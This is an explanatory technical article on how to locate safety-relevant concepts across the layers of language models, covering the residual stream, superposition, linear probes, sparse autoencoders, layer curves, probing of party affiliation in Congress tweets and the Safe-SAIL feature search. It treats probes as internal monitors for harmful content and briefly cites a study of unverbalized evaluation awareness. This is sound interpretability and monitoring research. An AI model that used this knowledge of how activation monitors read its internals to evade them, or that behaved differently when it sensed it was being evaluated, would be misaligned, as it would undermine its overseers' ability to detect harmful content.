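# Where large language models encode safety-relevant entities and concepts, layer by layer

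## Layers, the residual stream and what "encoded" means

A large language model turns a text into lists of numbers, changes those numbers in a fixed series of steps called layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next word. An open model of 2 to 9 billion parameters usually has a few dozen layers. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such models, have found that different kinds of information, such as a politician's name, the violence in a passage or the harmfulness of a request, can become available at different layers. A monitor that checks a model's internal numbers for dangerous content has to read a layer where that content shows up clearly. An intervention, which changes those numbers while the model runs, has to come before the layers that use the information, because a later change can't affect them.

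### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which start by splitting text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For simplicity, this example treats each word in "Yesterday Barack Obama spoke in Berlin" as one token. A lookup table called the embedding gives each token a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. At this stage, the vector for "Obama" contains no information about the rest of the sentence.

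Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). In these models, attention adds information from the vectors of earlier tokens to the current token's vector, while the MLP works on each token's vector separately. The vector at "Barack" therefore never receives anything from "Obama", which comes later. At "Obama", attention can bring in "Barack", and an MLP can then add what is associated with the full name, such as politics or the presidency, so the last token of a name is the natural place to look for information about the person.

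Write $h_l$ for one token's vector as it enters layer $l$. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give the step that modern models share:

$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l + a_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

Norm rescales the vector to a standard size before each part takes it in. (The attention part also takes in the vectors of the earlier tokens, which the notation hides.) Neither part overwrites anything. Both add, so after $L$ layers the vector is a running sum:

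$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as the channel through which all layers communicate. A layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix, and "writes" to it when it adds its result. The MLP output $m_l$ is what the feed-forward part of layer $l$ adds to the stream. After the last layer, one more matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

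### Directions and superposition

Single entries of the stream rarely mean anything on their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that read from or write to it, without changing the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a fixed vector, and they hope that the amount of it in an activation (the values of the internal vector for a given text) tracks some property of the text. They measure that amount by projection, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products.

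In a two-dimensional example, let the direction for violence be (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A report of a stabbing produces the activation (1.2, 1.6), so its score is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.0. A recipe produces (0.5, −0.3) and scores 0.06, so a threshold of 1 separates the two texts.

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that something this simple works even in a deep nonlinear network because the unembedding and part of the attention mechanism are linear maps. Information that passes through them has to lie in the same directions whatever the context. In Llama 3 8B, they compared the vector for a country's name with the vectors for indirect descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In 91.5% of attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention), the name lay closer to descriptions of its own country than to those of other countries.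 The argument doesn't cover information used only by MLPs, which are nonlinear. When they trained a two-layer transformer on modular division with an MLP in place of the linear output, the MLP reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear classifier on the same activations reached about 20%.

A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to each other, just as a plane has room for only two. A model that represents more properties than it has dimensions has to let their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks but cautioned that it was unclear how much would carry over to real ones.

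Overlap between directions causes interference. If the example also has a direction for sport, (1, 0), then a football report with a sport strength of 3 and no violence has the activation (3, 0). Its violence score is 1.8, nearly as high as the stabbing's. Projecting onto (0, 1.25) instead fixes this, giving 2.0 for the stabbing and 0 for the football report. With a third direction in the plane, this no longer works, because no readout can be at right angles to two different directions at once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, therefore split every such score into signal, cross-talk from other properties and a residual. Overlapping directions are workable because most properties are absent from most texts, so cross-talk is rare.

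### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe finds a readout from examples. A researcher collects activations at one layer for texts with and without some property, then fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is high for the texts that have it. The fitted $w$ is more like (0, 1.25) above than (0.6, 0.8), because it is chosen to separate the training texts and need not be the direction along which the model stores the property. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the information is there in linear form, but if it fails, a nonlinear readout may still recover the information. Shi and colleagues work through an example in which two rare properties share a single dimension, one pushing the value up and the other down. No linear readout explains more than half the variance of either property, while a readout with a cut-off at zero recovers both almost perfectly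 as they become rarer.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rebuild activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, $h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where most of the values $f_i$ are zero. Each dictionary entry is a feature, with its own direction $d_i$ and activation value $f_i$. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, typically used dictionaries 64 times as large as the model's vector and kept only the 32 largest values. For Pythia-70m, whose vectors have 512 entries, that makes 32,768 features. Training does not attach meanings to features, so a researcher names a feature after looking at the texts on which it is active, and the name is a hypothesis.

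*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) lists three usual places for an autoencoder: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The choice matters because the first two contain only what one layer adds, whereas the residual stream contains everything accumulated up to that point.

### Entities and concepts

An entity is a particular named thing, such as a politician, an organisation or a website. A concept is a general category, such as violence or harmfulness. "When did the Red Army Faction disband?" is a harmless question that names a terrorist group. "Write a leaflet to recruit for the Red Army Faction" is a harmful request that names the same group, and "How do I recruit angry teenagers into a violent cell?" is a harmful request that names nobody. If every harmful example in a probe's training set contains such a name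 and no harmless one does, the probe can get excellent results by detecting names, but it will then flag harmless history questions that contain them.

Entities and concepts are hard to separate completely, because an entity's vector contains concepts. Before Saurez and colleagues use the vector for "France" as a direction, they subtract the average vector for all the countries in the set to remove the part that represents being a country. The vector for a terrorist group presumably also has a large "terrorism" part, so a probe for terrorism may well respond to the group's name alone.

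### Three meanings of "encoded at layer 15"

The claim that a model encodes something at layer 15 can mean that a probe can read the information from the activations there. It can also mean that layer 15 writes the information, adding it to the residual stream through its own attention or MLP output. Or it can mean that later computation uses the information present in the stream at layer 15, so that removing it there changes the output.

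Imagine a model of 24 layers in which the MLP of layer 5 adds 2 units along a "politician" direction at the token "Obama", and no other layer adds or removes any. The attention part of layer 12 copies this to the next token, "spoke", where it makes words like "parliament" more likely. No later layer reads the direction at "Obama" again. For the stream at "Obama", just after each layer:

| After layer | Readable? | Written by this layer? | Used afterwards? |
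|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | no | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| 8 | yes | no | yes |
| 15 | yes | no | no |

A probe at layer 15 detects the information perfectly, but deleting that information there does not change the output. Deleting it at layer 8 does, although layer 8 neither added nor used it. A successful intervention therefore shows only that some later layer depends on the information.

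Real models show the same kind of gap. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text, a probe along a single direction separated spatial problems from logical ones throughout layers 0 to 15. Intervening along that direction had its largest effect at layer 5, where the probe's results did not stand out. Even within one layer, a probe can rely on parts of an activation that have little effect on the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) removed SAE features at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of true/false answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe.

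Changing a model's internal vectors can also affect its output even when probes cannot decode the relevant information from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) looked at image models that count objects. In early layers, swapping the vectors of the image patches that contain objects changed the predicted count, yet probes on those patches could not recover the count. Presumably, each patch held only local evidence, and the models computed the total in later layers, at other positions.

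Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from statistical presence to an account that predicts what the network will do in new cases. Claims that a feature can be read belong to the two lowest levels, and claims that the network uses it belong to the fifth. The levels don't cover which layer wrote the feature, so this requires a separate measurement, such as comparing the stream before and after a layer.

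### Why information outlasts the layer that wrote it

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so layer 5's output is still part of the sum at layer 25 unless a layer in between writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this, which frees up space. Csordás and colleagues looked for erasure in Llama 3.1 70B by comparing the direction of each layer's output with the direction of the stream. For much of the first half, the outputs tended to point against the stream, which suggests erasure. This changed sharply around the middle, and later layers mostly strengthened what was already present, with smaller contributions until the last few layers. Information that survives to the middle therefore has a good chance of staying readable to the end, though the researchers warn that superposition weakens this interpretation of the angles.

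Later layers may no longer depend on information that a probe can still read. The same study replaced one token's vector with an uninformative average, layer by layer, in Llama 3.1 8B. On a simple arithmetic question, every token mattered until about the middle of the model, and replacement in the second half had minimal effect. The stream also grows longer as layers add to it, so a contribution of length 2 is large in a stream of length 10 but small in one of length 50. The Norm step shrinks that contribution in proportion before a later layer reads it. A probe can compensate with larger weights, so it can still read a signal that has become faint for the model's own layers.

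Information can persist across layers without the same features staying active. Lawson and colleagues trained a single autoencoder on all layers of a model at once, mostly with the Pythia models. For a given token, many features were active at only one layer, although the researchers had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on. *Analyze Feature Flow* cites earlier work in which most residual stream features changed little from layer to layer. That work matched features between the dictionaries of different layers, however, and two layers can share a direction without it being active at both on the same token. A feature can also drop out of the 32 largest activations while its direction still carries some signal. It is safer to fit a new probe at every layer than to reuse one from another layer.

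### Comparing and counting layers

Layer 13 is halfway through Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and less than a third of the way through Gemma 2 9B, which has 42. Relative depth, a layer's number divided by the number of layers, puts both models on one scale. There is decent evidence that layers at the same relative depth correspond across models. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the 14B model, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compared which texts each layer places close together in 24 open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. For every pair of models, the groupings were more alike between layers at similar relative depths than between other layers.

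Relative depths match only loosely across models. In the paper's opening example, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B share 7 of the 10 nearest neighbours of one text. Those layers are at relative depths of 0.31 and 0.48, a gap of about a sixth of the model. One text is weak evidence, but a peak at 0.4 in one model and 0.5 in another is not a sign of a real difference.

Papers number layers differently. Wolfram and Schein count from 1 and take the vector at the end of each layer. Csordás and colleagues count from 0, with $h_0$ as the embedding and $h_l$ as the input to layer $l$, while in *MoRFI* (2026) $h_l$ is the stream after layer $l$. Some software returns the embedding as entry 0 of its list of layers. "The activation at layer 15" may therefore come after 15 layers of processing or after 16. Some researchers also take the last vector before the final normalisation, and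 others take it after. An error of one layer changes the relative depth in a 26-layer model by 0.04, which hardly matters when a concept is readable across ten layers, but matters a great deal for a claim about which layer writes something, because the error attributes the write to the wrong MLP.

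## Measuring a concept at every layer with linear probes

To find the layers at which a concept is readable, a researcher fits one linear probe per layer on the same texts and tests each probe on texts it has not seen. Plotting the test results against layer number gives a layer curve. The curve depends on the model, but also on what counts as a positive example, which texts the researcher collects, which token the probe reads, and which vector inside the layer it uses. Changing only the token can raise accuracy at the same layer from near chance to 87%.

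### Defining the label and collecting texts

The label needs a written definition clear enough that two people labeling the same texts would mostly agree. "Violence" could mean that a text describes violence, approves of it, or asks for help committing it. A probe trained to detect one of these may not detect the others.

The positive and negative texts should then differ in little besides the concept. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built such datasets for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They took 30,000 passages of one to three sentences from Project Gutenberg, a free library of e-books, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write pairs of new texts, each pair modelled on a passage, with the concept in one text and not in the other. In one pair for ambition, both texts are a quotation followed by the speaker and a manner of speaking, but Jake announces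 that he aims to reach a million followers, while Sarah posts that she needs her followers to see something.

GPT-4o then labelled every text again, using a prompt that the researchers had refined until its labels agreed with hand labels on more than 90% of at least 360 examples. They kept only pairs whose two texts received opposite labels, which left between 8,296 and 15,350 examples per concept. Matching removes differences in length and format, but other clues to the label may remain. The researchers checked the matching only by reading samples, and the training and test texts came from the same generator. If GPT-4o tends to use certain words when it writes about ambition, a probe could learn those words and still score just as well on the test texts.

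With safety concepts, names are an obvious source of such clues. The earlier questions about the Red Army Faction suggest a remedy, which is to use equal numbers of harmful requests and harmless questions and to name a group in half of each. A probe that detects only names then scores at chance.

Related texts should also stay on the same side of the train-test split. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, each with about seven true or false answers. It put 408 questions with all their answers into the fitting set and the other 409 into the test sets. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) probed for relations between two words, such as being opposites, and used no word in both training and test data. Safety datasets often need the same care, because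 many harmful prompts come from a small number of templates.

### Choosing the token

A layer has one vector for every token, but an ordinary linear probe takes only one vector per text. For a named entity, researchers usually take the vector at the last token of the name, as in the Obama example. For a request, they usually take the vector at the last token of the request or at one of the fixed tokens that the chat format inserts before the answer, because attention can carry information from the whole request to these positions. When the concept is spread over a passage, they can also average the vectors of all the passage's tokens.

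Abdelwahab and colleagues compared probes on the last token with probes on the average of all tokens, using the concept of ambition in Llama-3-8B. At layer 0, the embedding layer in their numbering, the last token gave about 50% accuracy and the average gave 87%. The last token of these texts is typically a full stop, and its embedding contains nothing about the words before it. The average includes information from every word, and words like "aim" and "million" are enough to suggest ambition. The average therefore reveals the concept at layer 0 only through the words in the text, but someone who looked at the average alone would conclude that the model already represents ambition before doing any processing.

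The average performed better at most layers, though the gap narrowed with depth, but it failed on long texts. Abdelwahab and colleagues also had 32-sentence stories written in which only two sentences expressed ambition. At layer 13, the output of the last-token probe rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell afterwards. A running average over all tokens so far did not show this pattern because the other thirty sentences diluted the signal from those two.

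The better rule for short texts depends on the concept. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Sadeghi and Becker found that averaging lowered the AUC for truthfulness from 0.957 to 0.941 but made no clear difference for the sentiment of restaurant and shop reviews (0.983 against 0.989). A positive review tends to be positive throughout, but an answer's truth may depend on its last word. Scoring every token and keeping the highest score did worse for both truthfulness (0.906) and sentiment (0.940). However, they fitted that probe only on last tokens, so this is weak evidence against a probe trained on all tokens.

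In chat models, moving the probe by a few tokens can also affect its performance. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would output a particular marker. Its best probe had a median AUC over four benchmarks of 0.661 at the header just before the model's reasoning and 0.609 at the start of the reasoning. Layer curves are comparable only if they choose the token by the same rule.

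### Choosing the vector inside the layer

The main activations to probe are the residual stream $h_{l+1}$ after layer $l$, the attention output $a_l$ and the MLP output $m_l$. A probe on the residual stream measures whether a concept can be read there, while a probe on either output comes closer to measuring what the layer adds to the stream.

*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) fits probes to both outputs and to the stream before and after each layer, at each of the last five tokens of the prompt. Comparing the stream before and after shows whether the layer made the concept easier to read. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) goes straight to the difference,

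$$\Delta_l = h_{l+1} - h_l = a_l + m_l,$$

and trains each probe on examples in one vocabulary and tests it on examples in another, so that familiar words can't give away the label.

A high probe score on $\Delta_l$ doesn't show that layer $l$ was the first to write the concept, because the layer computes its update from the stream and may repeat information already there. For example, a probe for violence might reach an AUC of 0.86 on the update of layer 9. If probes on the stream reach 0.60 before that layer and 0.85 after it, layer 9 probably supplied the information. If they reach 0.90 both before and after, layer 9 only repeated it.

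Diera and Scherp ran the comparison in three models, Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The residual stream gave the best results, and the attention output generally did worse. This is roughly what one would expect when many layers each add a little to the residual stream.

### Fitting a probe and scoring it

The standard probe is a logistic regression. At layer $l$, it turns the vector $h_l(x)$ for a text $x$ into a probability that the concept is present:

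$$p_l(x) = \sigma(w_l \cdot h_l(x) + b_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Fitting means choosing $w_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_l(x_i) + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_l(x_i)) \,\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w_l \rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the concept is present in text $i$ and 0 if it is not. The sum penalises confident wrong answers. The last term, the regularisation, penalises large weights. It is necessary because Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries per vector, and with fewer training texts than entries, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the training texts perfectly, whatever their labels. A larger $\lambda$ makes that kind of memorising harder. The researcher picks $\lambda$ by the same rule at every layer, on data outside the test set.

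Each entry of the vector should first be rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, using its mean and standard deviation over the training texts alone. For a concept with more than two classes, a softmax replaces $\sigma$ and gives one probability per class, as in *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026), which probes for five personality traits.

A simpler method skips the fitting and uses the difference of the class means as the direction:

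$$\Delta\mu_l = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1} h_l(x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=0} h_l(x_i)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of texts with and without the concept, and the score of a new text is $\Delta\mu_l \cdot h_l(x)$.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, puts both kinds of score on one scale. It is the probability that a random positive text scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three violent texts score 2.0, 1.1 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The violent text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. AUC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing layers whose scores have different ranges. A badly placed threshold can lower a probe's accuracy even when the probe ranks texts well.

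The difference of means often does much worse than a fitted probe because it ignores how much texts within a class vary. For example, suppose an activation has just two entries, which vary independently within each class. The class means are 2 apart on the first entry, with a standard deviation of 4 within each class, and 1 apart on the second, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference of means is (2, 1), so the noisier first entry gets twice the weight of the second. If the variation is bell-shaped, the AUC is 0.67. Dividing each weight by the variance of its entry changes the weights to (0.125, 4) and raises the AUC to 0.93.

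Sadeghi and Becker apply this correction in its general form,

$$w \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ again keeps the solution stable. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, each at about 0.44 of its depth. For truthfulness and sentiment, the corrected direction reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the plain difference of means reached 0.60 to 0.89. A low AUC for the difference of means is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing from a layer.

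### Onset, plateau and peak

Sadeghi and Becker repeated their measurement at ten layers of each model. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct show a typical layer curve. The third concept, "no correct answer", is about the model itself. The probe reads the last token of a factual question, before the model answers, and predicts whether all six of the model's attempts will fail to give the correct answer.

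| Layer | Truthfulness | Sentiment | No correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | 0.915 | 0.782 |
| 8 | 0.931 | 0.957 | 0.888 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.971 | 0.902 |
| 12 | 0.958 | 0.979 | 0.911 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.980 | 0.915 |
| 16 | 0.959 | 0.977 | 0.918 |
| 18 | 0.952 | 0.974 | 0.919 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.970 | 0.919 |
| 24 | 0.939 | 0.963 | 0.917 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.964 | 0.921 |

The peak is the layer with the highest AUC on held-out texts. The plateau is the range of layers whose AUC is close to the peak, for example within 0.03. The onset is the layer at which the concept becomes readable. A workable definition is the first layer where AUC is at least halfway from 0.5 to its peak. "Significantly above chance" is a poor definition because with enough test texts, even an AUC of 0.51 is significant. The 0.03 margin and the halfway threshold are conventions, and a researcher should fix them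 before looking at the curve.

By these definitions, all three concepts have their onset at layer 4 or earlier. The plateau begins by layer 8 for truthfulness and sentiment and by layer 10 for the third concept. All three plateaus last through layer 28, the last layer measured.

The peak is the least informative of the three numbers. For "no correct answer" it is at layer 28, twice as deep as for the other two concepts, but the AUC there is only 0.006 higher than at layer 14, and the 95% intervals overlap. When Sadeghi and Becker chose the best layer on one half of the held-out data and reported its AUC on the other, the peak for sentiment moved from layer 14 to layer 16. Diera and Scherp also found wide confidence intervals for the depth of the peak. On a curve this flat, "the concept is encoded at layer 14" mostly means that layer 14 scored slightly higher than the other layers.

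Diera and Scherp also report a centre of mass, the average layer number weighted by the probe's accuracy at each layer. It was near the middle of the model for every relation in all three models, but a flat accuracy curve would also put it exactly in the middle. Even if accuracy jumps from 0.5 to 0.95 halfway through a 32-layer model, the centre of mass is at only 0.58 of the depth, because each layer in the first half still has a weight of 0.5. Subtracting chance accuracy before weighting would move it to 0.76. Onset and plateau describe such a curve better than the centre of mass does.

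### Fixed choices of site and depth

Probing every layer and site takes a lot of computing. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, tested whether one fixed choice of layer and site would do nearly as well. They probed eight vectors per layer in nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages. They averaged over tokens and measured accuracy, using the residual stream after the last layer as the baseline.

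The winner was the output of the second normalisation step, which in the notation used earlier is $\text{Norm}(h_l + a_l)$, the input to the MLP. Reading it at 60% of the depth beat the baseline in all nine models, by 2.4 percentage points on average. That was 86.0% of what the best combination of layer and site could gain. Keeping to the residual stream and searching for its best layer recovered only 39.3%. For Llama 3 8B, the accuracies were:

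| Vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, last layer | 59.9% |
| Residual stream, 60% depth | 61.3% |
| MLP input, 60% depth | 62.3% |
| Best combination of layer and site | 62.8% |

The 86.0% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose this site and depth after seeing which ones did best on the test data, and 60% is the average best depth of the same nine models. The best depth was around 70% in the Qwen3 models and near 50% in the other two families.

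It is also a little odd that probes work best on the MLP input, because it is just the residual stream after attention, rescaled. Averaging over tokens may explain this. If a few tokens have much longer vectors than the rest, they dominate an average of the raw stream, while normalising each token first gives them all a similar weight. If averaging is the reason, the advantage would shrink for a probe that reads a single token. The MLP input at 50 to 70% of the depth seems a sensible starting point for a monitor, but Odonnat and colleagues tested general text classification, so a probe for harmful requests needs its own sweep.

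### A full sweep: party affiliation in tweets

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, ran such a sweep on a politically sensitive concept, using 190,491 tweets that members of the US Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023. Tam ran every tweet through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, kept the residual stream at the last token for each of the 32 layers, and fitted a logistic regression per layer to predict the party of the member who posted the tweet. Tam used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the tweets into five parts and tests each part with a probe fitted on the other four.

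| Layers | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.53–0.70 |
| 5–13 | 0.67–0.89 |
| 14 to the last | 0.92–0.945 |

The peak is at the last layer. Halfway from chance to the peak is 0.72, so the onset falls somewhere in layers 5 to 13, and the plateau runs from layer 14 to the end. Tam also steered the model at layer 18, where the cross-validated AUC is 0.935. (The figure of 0.945 that the paper gives for layer 18 elsewhere is not cross-validated.)

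Party affiliation becomes readable later than truthfulness or sentiment does in the same model. The choice of token may explain part of this delay, and the rest may arise because partisanship is a more abstract concept that needs more processing. Tam describes layers 5 to 13 as the place where an abstract political representation forms. But many tweets end in a link or a hashtag, and the curve at that token shows when information from the rest of the tweet arrives there. A probe on the average of all tokens would probably find a good deal of partisanship at layer 0, as Abdelwahab and colleagues did for ambition.

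At layer 18, the difference between the mean Republican and mean Democratic vectors gives an AUC of only 0.715. Partisanship may occupy several dimensions, as Tam infers from the gap between this result and the fitted probe's, but the gap isn't evidence of this, because the fitted probe is also a single direction. In the two-entry example above, reweighting one direction raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.93. Tweets by members of one party differ enormously in topic, tone and length, and if the party means also differ a little along those noisy directions, the difference of means gives them far too much weight. Sadeghi and Becker found similar gaps for truthfulness and sentiment.

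**Why the model's own answers are worse than the probe.** When Tam prompted the model to name the party of a tweet's author, it was right 64.4% of the time. According to Tam, many tweets, such as Senator Rand Paul's yearly "Happy Festivus", carry no partisan signal, and these lower accuracy without lowering AUC.

This can account for only part of the difference. Suppose that a share $q$ of each party's tweets is blank in this sense and that a perfect classifier gets all the others right. With equally many tweets from both parties, guessing on the blanks gives it an accuracy of $1 - q/2$. It ranks a pair of tweets, one from each party, at random only if both are blank, so its AUC is $1 - q^2/2$. Blank tweets therefore lower AUC less than they lower accuracy. But 71% of the tweets would have to be blank to reduce a perfect classifier's accuracy to 64.4%, and then no probe could exceed an AUC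 of 0.75. An AUC of 0.935 is possible only if at most 36% of the tweets are blank, and a perfect classifier would then still be right at least 82% of the time.

Most of the gap must have other causes. The model may name one party too readily, which hurts accuracy even if it ranks the tweets well. Ranking the tweets by the probability the model gives to "Republican" would make the comparison fairer. The probe also has the advantage of training on about 150,000 labelled tweets, so it can use any habit that correlates with party, including habits the model doesn't connect with party when it answers. Tam concludes that the model encodes more partisan information than it reports and uses it implicitly. The probe supports the first claim, in that the information is readable, but it can't show that the model uses the information.

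Tam then trained a sparse autoencoder at each layer and fitted the same kind of classifier to its feature values. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once. An earlier version without this hard limit left more than 27,000 features active per activation on average, too many for the code to be sparse.

| Layer | Probe on the full vector | Probe on 64 active features |
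|---|---|---|
| 0 | near chance | 0.53 |
| 18 | 0.935 | 0.911 |
| last | 0.945 | 0.944 |

The sparse code lags in the middle layers and catches up in the final ones. At layer 18, five of the ten features with the largest weights matched recognisable talking points. One of them responded to voting rights and democracy, and the thirty tweets that activated it most all came from Democrats. Another of the ten responded to heated rhetoric from both parties, and its top thirty tweets were split 16 to 14 between them.

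Tam thinks partisanship starts out spread over many directions and gradually consolidates into a few. Abdelwahab and colleagues found a similar result with another method. When they reduced the vectors of Llama-3-8B to their 80 main directions of variation before probing for ambition, accuracy was 80% at layer 15 and 88% at layer 32. With all 4,096 entries, accuracy was almost the same at both layers, at 91% and 92%. However, both methods of compression tend to keep whatever makes up a large part of the activation. The partisan signal might therefore occupy as many directions at the end as in the middle and only be larger, and we can't determine from these results which explanation is correct.

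Tam reports five-fold cross-validation but doesn't mention keeping each author's tweets in a single fold, although the dataset includes every author's Twitter handle. Congress has 535 voting members at a time, so a typical author presumably contributed hundreds of tweets. If the split was random, about four fifths of each author's tweets were in the training data whenever the probe was tested on the rest. Members of Congress rarely change party, so the probe could predict a tweet's party by identifying its author from a slogan, a home state or a link to a personal page.

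Such leakage would inflate the AUCs by an unknown amount. It could also distort the curve, since the inflation would be largest at the layers where authors are easiest to recognise. It would probably help the fitted probe more than the difference of means, which has no adjustable weights for picking out individual authors, so it may also explain some of the gap between 0.715 and 0.935. Tam notes that from layer 14 on, probes from different folds point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 or more. That doesn't rule out leakage, because random folds share authors.

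Repeating the cross-validation with all of an author's tweets in the same fold would measure how well the probe works on politicians who aren't in its training data. This would require only about 50 gigabytes for the last-token vectors, and the probes can be refitted without running the model again. Until someone does this, 0.935 is best understood as the AUC for new tweets by politicians whose other tweets were probably in the training data. The AUC is likely to be lower for politicians with no tweets in the training data.

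## Finding sparse features for sensitive subjects at several depths

A linear probe can only find the concept its labels define, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns thousands of features without labels. A researcher can then search these features for ones that respond to insults, adult websites or extremist groups. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model, for features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror. They covered layers 0, 8, 17, 26 and 35 of 36 (relative depths of 0, 0.22, 0.47, 0.72 and 0.97) and released 1,758 safety-related features with written explanations.

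### The TopK autoencoder

Safe-SAIL uses TopK autoencoders, a design that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adapted to language models. For an activation $x$, the network computes

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature, so multiplying by it gives each feature a score. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the directions for the $k$ features kept, each multiplied by its score, plus the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to minimise the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$.

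Earlier autoencoders kept every positive score and added a penalty to the loss, $\lambda$ times the sum of the scores, to reduce the number of features active at once. The penalty also pushed the scores of useful features below their best values, and the researcher had to find by trial and error which $\lambda$ gave the desired number of active features. With TopK, the researcher sets that number directly by choosing $k$.

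In the earlier two-dimensional example, the violence direction was (0.6, 0.8) and the sport direction was (1, 0), and projection gave a harmless football report at (3, 0) a violence score of 1.8. If these two directions are the whole dictionary, for both encoder and decoder, with $k = 1$ and no offset, TopK keeps only the report's sport score of 3. This removes the false violence score, and the reconstruction 3 × (1, 0) is exact. But a report of a stabbing at a football match, at (4.2, 1.6), scores 4.2 for sport and 3.8 for violence, so TopK sets the violence feature to zero even though the report describes violence. A feature at zero is therefore only weak evidence that the property is missing from the activation.

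Large dictionaries also tend to have many dead features, which stop firing during training. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in a 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features on the remaining error. Dead features were not much of a problem in Safe-SAIL, whose dictionaries are far smaller, with 20,480 features for vectors of 2,048 entries. In Weng and colleagues' chosen setting, 98% of the features fired at least once on the texts used for explanations.

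### Text pairs with and without a concept

To find the features that respond to a concept, Weng and colleagues built pairs of texts, much as Abdelwahab and colleagues did for ambition. They took a query that contains the concept and had a language model rewrite it without the concept, keeping the meaning, phrasing and structure as close as possible to the original. The evaluation set has 10,000 pairs, each labeled with one of the four subjects and a narrower category within it, such as "insult" under violence or "cult" under politics.

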